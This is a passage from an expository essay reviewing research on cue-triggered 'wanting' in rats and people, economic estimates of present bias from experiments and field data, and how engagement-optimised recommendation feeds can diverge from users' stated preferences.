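The cues in that experiment had only ever predicted something pleasant, so their pull could still have come from the stored value of past rewards. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a cue that had only ever predicted something disgusting. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who developed the incentive-sensitization theory with Berridge.)

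In an experiment with 12 rats, a tube squirted salt solution about three times as salty as seawater into a rat's mouth whenever a particular metal lever slid out of the wall. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sucrose, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sucrose lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

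The researchers then injected two drugs that mimic the effects of sodium deficiency, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sucrose lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever. Once their sodium levels recovered, the salt lever became partly repellent again.

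A learner that relied on cached values would have kept avoiding the lever until it tasted salt in the new state and found it pleasant, but these rats changed their behavior before tasting salt in that state. The experiment is therefore good evidence that how strongly a cue attracts an animal can differ sharply from the cue's learned value.

The salt-lever experiment is weaker evidence that "wanting" can diverge from liking, because the rats also showed signs of liking. Over 80% of them made the facial movements associated with pleasant tastes while the lever was present. When the rats later tasted the salt, they mostly reacted as if they liked it.

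The evidence on goals is mixed. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which rats with a new salt appetite failed to perform actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted it in that state. This suggests that a cue's pull can change before goal-directed action does. But in another study they cite, sodium-depleted rats immediately pressed a lever associated with salt more often. Robinson and Berridge point out that this lever was also a cue, so the rats may have pressed it because the lever itself attracted them.

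### Adding the body's state to the cue's value

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea behind these experiments to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the motivating properties of the reward it is associated with. Toates added that a cue's power to motivate depends on the body's current state, just as food tastes better to someone who is hungry.

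Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put this into a formula. Let r be the immediate reward that an animal has learned to expect after a cue, V(next) the learned value of whatever comes later, and γ the discount factor. The cue's motivational value is then one of the following:

- multiplicative: κ × r + γV(next)
- additive: r + log κ + γV(next)

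The number κ (kappa) represents the relevant bodily state. It is 1 if the state is the same as during learning, above 1 if the animal has become hungrier or more sensitive to the reward, and below 1 if the animal is full. In either version, κ = 1 leaves the learned value unchanged.

Explaining the salt experiment requires the additive version. In the paper's simulation, a cue for an unpleasant taste acquires a value of nearly −1.3. Multiplying this by a κ of 5 would make the cue more repellent, at −6.5. Adding ln 5, about 1.6, raises the value to 0.3, so the cue becomes attractive. The additive version also keeps similar rewards in order. If three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3, the mildest is still the best after adding 4 to each, whereas multiplying by −1 would make the saltiest the best.

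Zhang and colleagues tested the multiplicative version with two cues presented in sequence before a sucrose reward. If the sucrose is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the first cue has a value of 0.9 whatever κ is, because no reward comes directly after it. The second cue comes just before the sucrose, so its value equals κ. If amphetamine doubles κ, only the second cue should become more attractive.

The researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Amphetamine selectively strengthened the neurons' response to the second cue, as did an earlier series of large doses followed by a month without the drug. If these neurons had responded only to cached values, their responses to the cues should not have changed until the rats had learned from further rewards.

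Zhang and colleagues also note that the multiplicative formula has the same form as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Dividing it by κ gives r + (1/κ)γV(next), so a κ of 2 affects a choice in the same way as halving the value of everything later. An observer who sees someone take a nearby snack could therefore mistake a temporary surge of "wanting" for a general preference for the present. Testing other rewards could help distinguish the two, because present bias should favor any immediate reward, while κ can differ from one reward to another, as it did when the salt appetite changed the rats' response to the salt lever but not to the sucrose lever.

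The model keeps learned values and predictions separate from momentary motivation, so someone can "want" a drug intensely without expecting to enjoy it. But this separation is an assumption. Nobody measured κ independently in the salt experiment. Robinson and Berridge assume it became large in the new state, as it must for the model to explain the change in the rats' response. An economist could describe the same behavior without a separate "want," using a reward function that includes the body's sodium level.

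### The cue may call a goal to mind

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that κ leaves out the most important step. The salt appetite has to raise the value of the salt lever without changing the sucrose lever's. A cached value of −1.3 doesn't show whether it came from salt, an electric shock or anything else. To apply the right κ, the brain must know that the lever predicts *saltiness*, and that knowledge is already a simple model of the world.

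Dayan and Berridge propose that the cue brings its outcome to mind and the brain evaluates that outcome in the body's current state. In the simplest case, the cue's value is r(salty taste, current state), plus the value of any later outcomes evaluated the same way. This would explain why the lever became attractive before the rats had tasted salt again. But the rats had only unpleasant memories of intense salt, and Dayan and Berridge say nobody has yet fully worked out how the brain calculates a value it has never experienced.

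This kind of evaluation doesn't have to involve deliberate planning. In an earlier study they cite, rats could still use what they had learned about salt after their neocortex was removed. Their proposal therefore doesn't imply that the rats' "want" is a cognitive desire, but it makes the two harder to tell apart, because experimenters often treat sensitivity to an outcome's current value as a sign of goal-directed action. The rats' attraction to the salt lever was extremely sensitive to salt's current value.

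The rats' response still didn't meet the other condition for goal-directed action, because it didn't depend on a belief that it would work. The lever was not salty, and pressing it had never produced salt. Dayan and Berridge think such responses would probably persist even if they made the outcome worse. An observer could look for something similar in the woman at the donut shop. If she lingers at the window when she knows the shop is closed, a plan to buy a donut can't explain it.

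Goal-directed behavior can also survive devaluation. In a study by Holland that Dayan and Berridge discuss, a cue for a devalued food still made rats press harder for that food, although they put their heads into the food dish less often. The standard explanation is that the cue had a cached value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the rats may instead have had a vague expectation of "tasty food" that didn't include the particular taste the experimenter had spoiled. They compare this to walking past a building, smelling something cooking and feeling hungry without knowing what the food is.

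They propose a way to distinguish these explanations. Someone who reads that street food in London is unhygienic may stop responding to its smell before having a bad meal there. The news can have this effect if the response comes from a vague expectation of street food, but not if it comes from a cached number.

Later models put the bodily state into the reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) gives an ordinary reinforcement learner a *drive function*, which measures how far the body is from a healthy balance. In a simple model of this kind, the reward is how much an outcome reduces that distance. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a mouthful of salt solution adds 3. The mouthful is worth 3 to a rat at 5, because the distance falls from 5 to 2, and −3 to a rat already at 10, because the distance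 rises from 0 to 3. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (2022) reports that such a learner reproduces both approach to and avoidance of sodium, depending on its concentration. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) also lets the body's state change how much a learned reward influences choice, and treats the salt findings as a good fit with incentive salience.

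These models show that several mechanisms can produce the same change in behavior. In a homeostatic model, the sodium-depleted rat has a new reason to value salt, whereas in the κ model its learned values stay the same and the cue's power to attract it changes.

### Cues and craving in people

Human experiments have found related effects. Dayan and Berridge cite an economics study in which people would pay more for a product when it was physically in front of them. They also cite studies of Pavlovian-instrumental transfer in people, which implicate a brain circuit related to the one found in rats, and studies that link human dopamine release to rewards and their cues.

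The higher bids could come from a "want" triggered by the sight of the product. They could also arise because people can inspect a real product, judge its size and feel sure that they will receive it, or because some remember how much they enjoy it. A brain scan can show that a cue and dopamine activity go together, but not which of these thoughts or urges changed the bid.

Outside the laboratory, it is also hard to separate the effect of a cue from the effect of a shorter wait. The smokers whose craving rose near the end of a long flight are an example. If the pilot announced a two-hour delay just before landing and their craving fell, both explanations would fit, because the news lengthens the wait and also makes the surroundings a weaker sign that they can soon smoke.

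The strongest evidence for "wanting" comes from combining research on rats and people, though neither fully makes up for the other's limits. Researchers can inject a drug into a precise part of a rat's brain, a degree of control they rarely have with people. But only people can tell them about their plans and feelings, such as that they want to quit smoking or no longer enjoy a drug. Zhang and colleagues apply their model to people with addictions who "want" drugs that they know are unlikely to be pleasant or worth it. This is plausible, since rats and people share much of the relevant brain circuitry. But to get from how hard a rat works to a person's conflict with her own goals, researchers also have to rely on what people say about those goals.

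### One effect, several explanations

A calculation shows what a cue experiment can establish without such reports. Suppose an office puts out a snack that is covered on some days and visible on others. The log-odds of taking it (the natural logarithm of the chance of taking it divided by the chance of leaving it) are V + K, where V is the cognitive value of taking the snack compared with leaving it, and K is the cue's pull plus anything else that affects the choice.

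On days without the visible cue, people take the snack 27% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of −1. With the cue they take it 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of +1. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | V | K without the cue | K with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cue adds an urge | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| People overlook the snack without the cue | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| The cue changes the snack's cognitive value | −1 without the cue, 1 with it | 0 | 0 |

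People may prefer to leave the snack but often give in when they see it (the urge account), or they may prefer to have it but often fail to think of it (the overlooking account). Overlooking needn't be extreme. If people notice the snack on 37% of the days when it is covered, and take it 73% of the time when they notice it, they will take it on about 27% of those days (0.37 × 0.73 ≈ 0.27). On the third account, seeing the snack might show that it is fresh.

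If V stays constant, the experiment shows that K rises by 2, but it doesn't identify V, because for any value of V, setting K to −1 − V without the cue and 1 − V with it gives the same choices. Observing more people would make the 27% and 73% estimates more precise but still wouldn't identify V. Assuming that K is zero without the cue would decide in favor of the urge account, but it would also rule out overlooking without testing for it.

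### What other measurements would add

**Devaluation** shows whether the choice depends on the snack's current value. Suppose that after a large meal the shares fall to 5% without the cue and 27% with it, so both log-odds fall by 2. V has then fallen from −1 to −3 on the urge account, and from 1 to −1 on the overlooking account. If the meal didn't change K, we can infer the change in V but not its starting value. In the κ model, fullness also weakens the cue, so even a smaller cue effect after the meal wouldn't show which part had changed.

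An experimenter who knew V in one condition could better distinguish the urge account from the overlooking account. If taking the snack and leaving it were equally good, V would be 0. People would then take the covered snack 50% of the time on the urge account and 12% on the overlooking account. But to know that V is 0, the experimenter needs some other measure of how much people value the snack.

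A change in bodily state can show whether the cue's effect depends on past rewards. Suppose a cue becomes attractive when a person is in a state she has never been in, before she has tried its outcome again. Her stored experience of that outcome can't explain the change, so K can't be a simple cached value. But to attribute the whole change to K, the experimenter must assume that V has stayed the same. That is a strong assumption for people, because someone who learns that she is short of salt can work out that salty food would now do her good.

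A dopamine manipulation can provide the missing information if the experimenter makes a strong enough assumption. Suppose a drug leaves the share without the cue at 27% (log-odds of −1) but raises the share with the cue to 95% (log-odds of 3). This resembles the effect of amphetamine on the rats. Assume that the drug multiplies K by some number other than 1 and doesn't affect V. Since the log-odds without the cue didn't change, K must be zero there and V must be −1. The cue's pull was therefore 2 before the drug and 4 after it.

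On the overlooking account, if the drug doubled K, it would instead lower the log-odds without the cue from −1 to −3 and leave them at 1 with the cue. But there is little reason to expect a drug that strengthens urges to double the effect of failing to notice a snack. A defender of this account could say that V is 1, that people still overlook the covered snack, and that the drug creates a new urge of 2 when they see it. The experiment would then show that the drug can produce a "want", but not that a "want" caused the choices people made before taking it.

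Wyvell and Berridge similarly assume that behavior without the cue reveals the goal. In discussing another experiment, they describe performance without the cue as "more related to expectations of hedonic value based on previous experience". This is reasonable for a trained rat that has the lever in front of it throughout the session and is unlikely to have overlooked it, but less reasonable when the reward is easy to overlook, like a snack in a covered dish.

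Verbal reports can help with this problem because the experimenter can ask people whether they knew about the covered snack. If nearly all say they did, and their reports are accurate, overlooking the snack can't explain why they took it so rarely. The experimenter could also tell everyone that there is a snack under the cover. If they still took it only 27% of the time, that would be strong evidence that overlooking wasn't the cause. If the share rose to 73%, the result would be ambiguous, because the announcement might have reminded them of something they wanted or set off an urge by making them imagine it.

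Asking people how much they want the snack is less straightforward. During a craving, a person may report the craving itself or, if it embarrasses her, only her plan to eat less. Asking her earlier, away from the snack, makes her less likely to report a craving, but her cognitive desire may change during the day. The experimenter must therefore assume that the question measures the same V that influences the later choice. A rating of 7 out of 10 also has no fixed equivalent in log-odds, so it can't supply the missing value of V without some way to convert it.

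It would be more useful to ask people whether they would rather take the snack or leave it, because that question has a natural zero. If people away from the snack say they would rather leave it, and say they knew it was there on the covered days, the urge account becomes much more credible than the overlooking account. A drug effect that appears only with the cue would further support the urge account. Someone could still claim that V was positive all along, but would have to explain why people knew about the snack, wanted it, said otherwise and usually left it. Rejecting that claim requires trusting people's reports about their own goals, which choices alone can't justify.

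## Economic estimates of present bias from experiments and field data

Another way to separate a person's goals from a momentary pull is to have her choose before the moment comes, and then see whether she chooses differently when it does. Economists usually describe such changes with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. If payoffs are u₀ today, u₁ tomorrow and so on, a person values them at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

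Here δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor, and β, which is at most 1, is an extra discount factor applied to everything after today. This β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann formula. A person with β below 1 is *present-biased*.

Suppose a man has to clean his oven this weekend. The job will take 10 units of effort on Saturday or 12 on Sunday, when he will be tired. His present-bias parameter is β = 0.8 and his daily discount factor is δ = 0.99.

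| When he decides | Cost of cleaning on Saturday | Cost of cleaning on Sunday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 0.8 × 0.99 × 10 ≈ 7.9 | 0.8 × 0.99² × 12 ≈ 9.4 | Saturday |
| Saturday | 10 | 0.8 × 0.99 × 12 ≈ 9.5 | Sunday |

On Friday, β applies to both days, so it doesn't affect his choice between them. On Saturday it applies only to Sunday, so he puts the job off. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.79 would also put it off on Saturday, for the same 9.5, but he would have planned on Friday to do the job on Sunday. An observer who sees only Saturday's choice can't tell the two men apart.

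### Why a long record of choices isn't enough

Much field data consists of choices made in the moment, such as purchases or visits to a doctor. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, restate a result that goes back to John Rust, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, that some utility function fits the choices perfectly whatever discount factor the analyst assumes. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove the same for every pair of present-bias parameter β and discount factor δ, even when the person correctly foresees her own bias. As with the IRL theorems on hyperbolic agents, more data of the same kind don't help tell these pairs apart.

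For example, suppose a gym visit takes effort today and brings a benefit worth 10 tomorrow, and a woman goes on half of all days. If her choices follow the Boltzmann formula with its error parameter set to 1, the effort must offset the discounted benefit. She could go this often because the effort is worth −9 to her and she gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9, or because the effort is worth −5 and the weight is 0.5.

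Economists try to solve this with an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some variable changes future payoffs but not present ones. On randomly chosen mornings, her employer might promise that if she goes today, she will receive a payment tomorrow that will be worth 1 to her then. If she goes on two out of three of those mornings, her log-odds of going have risen from 0 to 0.69, so her weight on tomorrow is 0.69 and the disutility of the effort is 6.9. The calculation assumes that the promise doesn't make today's workout more or less pleasant.

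In real applications, researchers look for variables that work like the promised payment. Abbring and Daljord discuss an American drug insurance scheme in which patients paid 25% of their annual drug costs between $275 and $2,510, and 100% of those between $2,510 and $5,726. A patient who ignores the future changes her spending only when she reaches $2,510, while one who looks ahead and expects to reach it cuts back earlier, even though the price she pays today has not changed.

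But an exclusion restriction doesn't always leave a single possible discount factor. Abbring and Daljord construct an example in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the same choices. The stakes tomorrow depend on how much the person will care about the days after that, so a high discount factor with small stakes can produce the same response as a low one with large stakes. They prove that only finitely many discount factors can fit if the analyst can rule out values arbitrarily close to 1. They also point out that researchers often cite Magnac and Thesmar for a stronger result than the two proved. Magnac and Thesmar's restriction compares the values of two particular sequences of choices, which is hard to justify in practice, and it doesn't follow from the simpler assumption that today's payoff stays the same.

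Present bias adds a further difficulty because the weight of 0.69 is the product βδ, which could come from β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 or from no present bias and a very low δ of 0.69. Offering a payment due in two days, which has a weight of βδ², would help only a little. With that offer, the woman would go to the gym on 66.5% of days if β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, and on 65.5% if β = 0.75 and δ = 0.924. Telling these two cases apart would take roughly 8,000 days of observation, even if the observer already knew βδ exactly. In simulations of a three-period model, Abbring and colleagues similarly found that researchers can estimate the product precisely but each factor only poorly. They suggest designing studies around preference reversals or demand for commitment instead.

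The conditions that Cao and colleagues give for inferring an investor's discounting don't cover the case of the man with the oven. Their model assigns weights to calendar dates, such as the year when college fees fall due, so the investor's ranking of two dates doesn't change as they approach.

### Mammograms and a theorem about nothing

Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, used an exclusion restriction to study why nearly a quarter of women in the United States skipped recommended mammograms. A scan is unpleasant now and may prevent illness or death later. One of their variables was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after the age of 70, which plausibly affects how long the woman can expect to live but not how unpleasant the scan is. They estimated β at about 0.72, and the β that women expected their future selves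 to have at about 0.99. By these estimates, the women were present-biased and almost completely naive about it.

The restriction is open to doubt, since a woman whose mother died young may also find the scan more frightening. The published version of the paper also claimed to prove that data of this kind almost always determine all the parameters, because the model has more equations than unknowns. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that this theorem has no content. Its proof establishes that *no* parameters fit almost all conceivable data sets. The data sets that the model could produce are all among the exceptions, which the theorem does not cover.

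In their counterexample, a model has two unknowns and predicts three measurements, each equal to the sum of the unknowns. The model has more equations than unknowns, but the measurements determine only the sum. The counterexample doesn't show that the mammography estimates are wrong. Abbring and colleagues later wrote that Fang and Wang's model may well be identified, but the original theorem gives no reason to think so.

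Studies of this kind assume that a person really wants what her long-run self would choose, that is, what she would choose if β were 1. This assumption doesn't follow from the medical records, because a woman who hates mammograms and discounts consistently could skip just as many as a woman with present bias.

### The same work, chosen twice

Researchers learn more by observing the same decision both in advance and when the time comes. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) asked students to divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. The students chose once ahead of time and again on the earlier date, when some of the work was immediate. One of their decisions, picked at random, then determined how much they had to do on each date.

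When the work was immediate, students assigned about 9% less of it to the earlier date than they had planned, and the estimated β was about 0.9. In a companion study in which people divided money between dates, β was about 0.97, close to the value of 1 that means no present bias.

The difference probably arises because people don't have to spend money when they receive it. Someone offered $20 today or $22 next week can take the $22 and pay for tonight's dinner out of her savings. Her choice reveals something about her need for cash and her trust in the experimenter, but little about how impatient she is for dinner. She can't save an hour of transcription work the way she can save money. Choices about money may therefore hide a present bias that people have about experiences.

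The effort result doesn't depend on guessing how unpleasant the work is, because each student faces the same tasks both times, but it does assume that nothing relevant changed in between. A headache on the day is new information, and a student who responds to it isn't being inconsistent. Such surprises should roughly cancel out across students if they forecast well on average, but students who regularly underestimate how busy they will be would also cut back, even without present bias. The result also matters for interpreting "wanting", which can look like present bias in a formula. The Greek-letter task has no obvious reward cue, such as a smell or a shop window, so it seems unlikely that all present bias comes from such cues, although students' phones may have supplied one.

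The design doesn't favor the earlier or the later decision, since either could count. Calling the cutback a bias gives more authority to the earlier decision, which the participant made when she didn't have to do the work yet.

A meta-analysis by Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, combined 81 estimates from 62 papers and found an average β of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. Correcting for selective publication raised the overall average to 0.87. Another meta-analysis, by Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), covered only experiments in which people divide a budget between dates, and found an average closer to 1. Both found large differences between studies and signs that researchers had over-reported present bias. The average person is probably somewhat present-biased, but 0.87 is not a reliable estimate of β for a particular person's snacking.

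Recent experiments suggest that even the effort estimates depend on details of the design. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent. They showed far more present bias when a choice was certain to take effect. Many experiments, including the Greek-letter experiment, pick one of several decisions at random to count, so no choice is certain to take effect and they may understate the bias.

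Cerrone (2026) reports an experiment on how well people foresee their present bias. The number of tasks fell by 14% in participants' actual choices and by 10% in their predictions, which suggests that they foresaw much of their present bias but not all of it. Earlier studies had assumed that people are equally present-biased, and equally aware of it, for effort and for money. Cerrone estimated present bias and awareness separately for effort and money, and found that assuming equal awareness can distort the other estimates.

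### How much phone use people would rather do without

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) applied the same ideas to behavior that people repeat many times a day. They published their model and analysis plan before their experiment with about 2,000 smartphone users.

For three weeks, some participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media and similar apps. Their use fell by almost an hour a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it was still lower by about 19 minutes a day. This is evidence of habit formation, because participants were no longer being paid to stay off the apps.

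Other participants got a free tool for setting limits on their own future screen time. They weren't paid to use it, but it reduced their screen time by about 16%. A person whose preferences stayed the same over time would have had no use for it. Participants also tended to underestimate their future phone use, so they were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

To combine these results, Allcott and colleagues fitted a model in which use today makes use tomorrow more attractive, and temptation makes people use their phones more than they would choose in advance. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, about twice the 16% effect of the limits measured in the experiment. The estimate is higher partly because each extra hour in the model strengthens the habit, so the effects of temptation build up over time. The 31% therefore also depends on the model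 being right about how habit and temptation interact.

The limits may also have measured more than self-control. Some participants may have set them because they thought the researchers hoped they would, and a limit can also remind someone who has lost track of time. But participants also reported that they were less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to procrastinate, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. Those reports make it less likely that the limits only kept people from something they wanted.

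In a June policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) repeat the estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for about a third of participants' use. The brief mentions K.G.M. v. Meta, the March 2026 decision that held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. It draws on the original experiment, so it has no new data on how people use the apps of 2026.

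This work treats the self who sets the limits as the authority on what the user wants. A summary of the brief recommends interventions that help users follow their "own long-run preferences". Many users would probably agree in this case, since they chose the limits themselves. But a person who sets a limit on Sunday evening may not fully appreciate what a conversation with friends will be worth to her on Wednesday.

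### Contracts to exercise more, and to exercise less

According to the theory of commitment, paying to restrict one's later choices is evidence of foreseeing a temptation and wanting to resist it. Augenblick and colleagues found some support for this. When they offered students a free way to make their earlier division of the work more likely to count, about 59% took it, and those students had tended to be more present-biased than the others. But hardly any students would pay even 25 cents for it.

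In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 gym members a choice between a fixed sum of money and a contract that paid the same sum only if they went to the gym at least a certain number of times. Nobody could earn more by taking the contract, so the only apparent reason to want it was as an incentive to exercise. Many members took it, and it made them exercise more.

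Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that paid only if members visited the gym *fewer* than a certain number of times. A few people may want help exercising less, but someone who needs a penalty to make them go shouldn't also want a penalty for going. About half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer.

Suppose that, of 100 gym members, 20 want help with going to the gym, 20 accept any contract they are offered, and 60 refuse them all. Forty will take the contract for more visits, and 20 of those will also take the other one. A researcher who offered only the contract for more visits would count 40 people with a self-control problem, twice the true number. The 20 who accept everything may have misread the offer, guessed carelessly at its value, or assumed that a contract from a university must be good for them.

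Carrera and colleagues also looked for self-control problems in how much members valued being paid to visit the gym. Suppose a member expects to make 12 visits next month and the gym will pay her an extra dollar for each. If she has no wish to change her behavior, that is worth about $12 to her. If she values it at $15, the additional $3 suggests that she wants the incentive to change how often she goes. Time inconsistency measured this way had little relation to members' demand for contracts. When the researchers gave members information that made them more aware of their own inconsistency, demand for contracts fell. This makes sense if people sign because they are too optimistic. A member who expects to go 12 times sees little risk in the contract, but one who knows she will probably go only eight times expects to lose the money.

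The measure based on dollars per visit is the better guide to what members want. Careless answers to it are as likely to be too low as too high, whereas careless answers about a contract can only add to the number of people who appear to want one. But the dollar measure relies on members predicting their visits honestly and understanding what the incentive is worth.

A commitment contract puts the preferences a person has when signing it above those they have later. Carrera and colleagues instead judge the contracts by the preferences of the long-run self in the β and δ model. By that standard, they estimate that offering the contracts made members worse off on average, because too many signed up and then missed the target. A subsidy for each visit could have increased exercise by the same amount with less loss to members. Some members signed both a contract to go to the gym more and a contract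 to go less, so a helper who took every signature as a true preference would have to encourage and discourage their visits at the same time.

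## Recommendation feeds that learn from clicks

A social media feed works much like the smart pantry. It records what people click on and how long they watch, then supplies more of the same. Platforms have far more data than any experimenter, but nearly all of it comes from choices made in the moment. They have little data like the gym contracts or advance work plans, which gave some sign of what people had intended.

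In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which measures their happiness by engagement, meaning how much they consume. They show that even this platform can make its users worse off.

### Two users with identical sessions

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. System 2, which is deliberate, gets an average value of v from each item while it is interested. After each item it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, it gets nothing from further items in that session. System 1 reacts only to the item on the screen, and with probability p it makes the user go on to the next item without considering whether to leave. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead.

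System 2's interest lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) items, each worth v − W. System 1 then keeps her there for an average of p/(1 − p) more, each of which costs W. So:

- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It anticipates what system 1 will do, so if the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

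In an invented example calculated from the model, Ana's feed is mostly science videos and Ben's is mostly celebrity gossip. For both of them, v = 4 and W = 1.

| User | q | p | Items system 2 wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Their session lengths have the same distribution, because swapping q and p doesn't change the probability of any given length. Both have a 10% chance of stopping after one item and a 13% chance of stopping after two. A platform that records only session lengths can never tell them apart, even though Ana gets seven times as much value from the app.

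As in the dual-self models, the planner, here system 2, has priority, so Ben's four extra items count only as lost time. If his enjoyment of the gossip also counted, his utility would be higher.

### Engagement rises until the user quits

Platforms often improve their feeds with *A/B tests*, in which they show different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Suppose a platform gradually makes Ben's feed harder to put down, raising p while q and v stay the same.

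| p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Each change looks like an improvement until Ben suddenly stops using the app. At p = 0.9 he would average 11 items per session with a utility of −3, so he prefers not to start. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can change only p, the value that maximizes session length gives the user exactly zero utility.

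A platform shouldn't always make p as low as possible, because videos that appeal to system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2. In that case, raising p can help the user up to a point. Engagement can also mislead even when p is zero. If a short, clear repair video has q = 0.5 and v = 4, the user watches two items on average and gets a utility of 6. If a padded series has q = 0.8 and v = 1.5, she watches five on average and gets 2.5. She watches more because the padded series takes longer to teach the same thing, not because she is tempted.

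Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very hard to put down and all of it has about the same value. But a platform can't check either condition from session lengths.

### What would tell Ana from Ben

One proposal is to survey users after sessions of different lengths. Longer sessions eventually become more satisfying if q is greater than p, and less satisfying if p is greater than q. In the example, a ten-item session is worth an average of 23.7 to Ana but only 0.3 to Ben, and his longer sessions leave him worse off than not visiting at all. The platform could also ask people how much they had wanted to watch. Ana would say about five items and Ben about two. Both methods depend on accurate answers.

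Platforms could also experiment with the app's design. A suggested break gives system 2 a chance to end the session, while autoplay makes that chance less likely. If a pause after every item always freed the user from system 1's pull, Ana's sessions would shrink from six items to five, and Ben's from six to two. Like covering the donut shop's window, this test assumes that the change affects only impulse, so the pause must change p but not how much system 2 values the videos. An annoying pause might drive away people who were enjoying themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that conclusions from design changes rest on the designer's intuition about what each change does, and "cannot be inferred from data alone".

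### An audit of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feeds. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all their tweets in random order and rated whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

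The recent tweets served as a baseline that reflected each user's choice of whom to follow. But a difference from this baseline wouldn't prove that the algorithm exploits impulses, because people may want the angriest posts from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for them. The survey question tested this possibility.

Participants rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than those in the baseline, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the baseline. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24), and left readers feeling worse about their opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed.

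So engagement was a slightly useful guide overall to what people said they wanted, but a poor one for political content. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' view that engagement can be a good signal for some content and a bad one for other content. The result doesn't show that users were giving in to temptation, because they may want more political anger than they say they do.

Milli and colleagues then reranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by the survey answers. The ten highest-rated were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed based on considered answers could therefore give people more of what they already agree with. The result is exploratory, and the pool may have contained few civil tweets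 from opponents, since the algorithm had chosen about half of it.

### Some clicks are better evidence than others

Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that an algorithm could learn more from actions people think about and less from those they take automatically, and they support this with evidence from Facebook. As Milli and colleagues describe the study, ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced this. The Twitter results showed the opposite for political groups. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference, in which case slowing people down wouldn't remove it.

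Recent evidence from X (formerly Twitter) shows how much the type of action matters. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They asked the users about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then measured how well the users' ranking of the values matched the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

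Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (0.30), but the values the algorithm amplified conflicted slightly with theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was clearer for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a very slight match for Republicans.

| Action | Match with Democrats' values | Match with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
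| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
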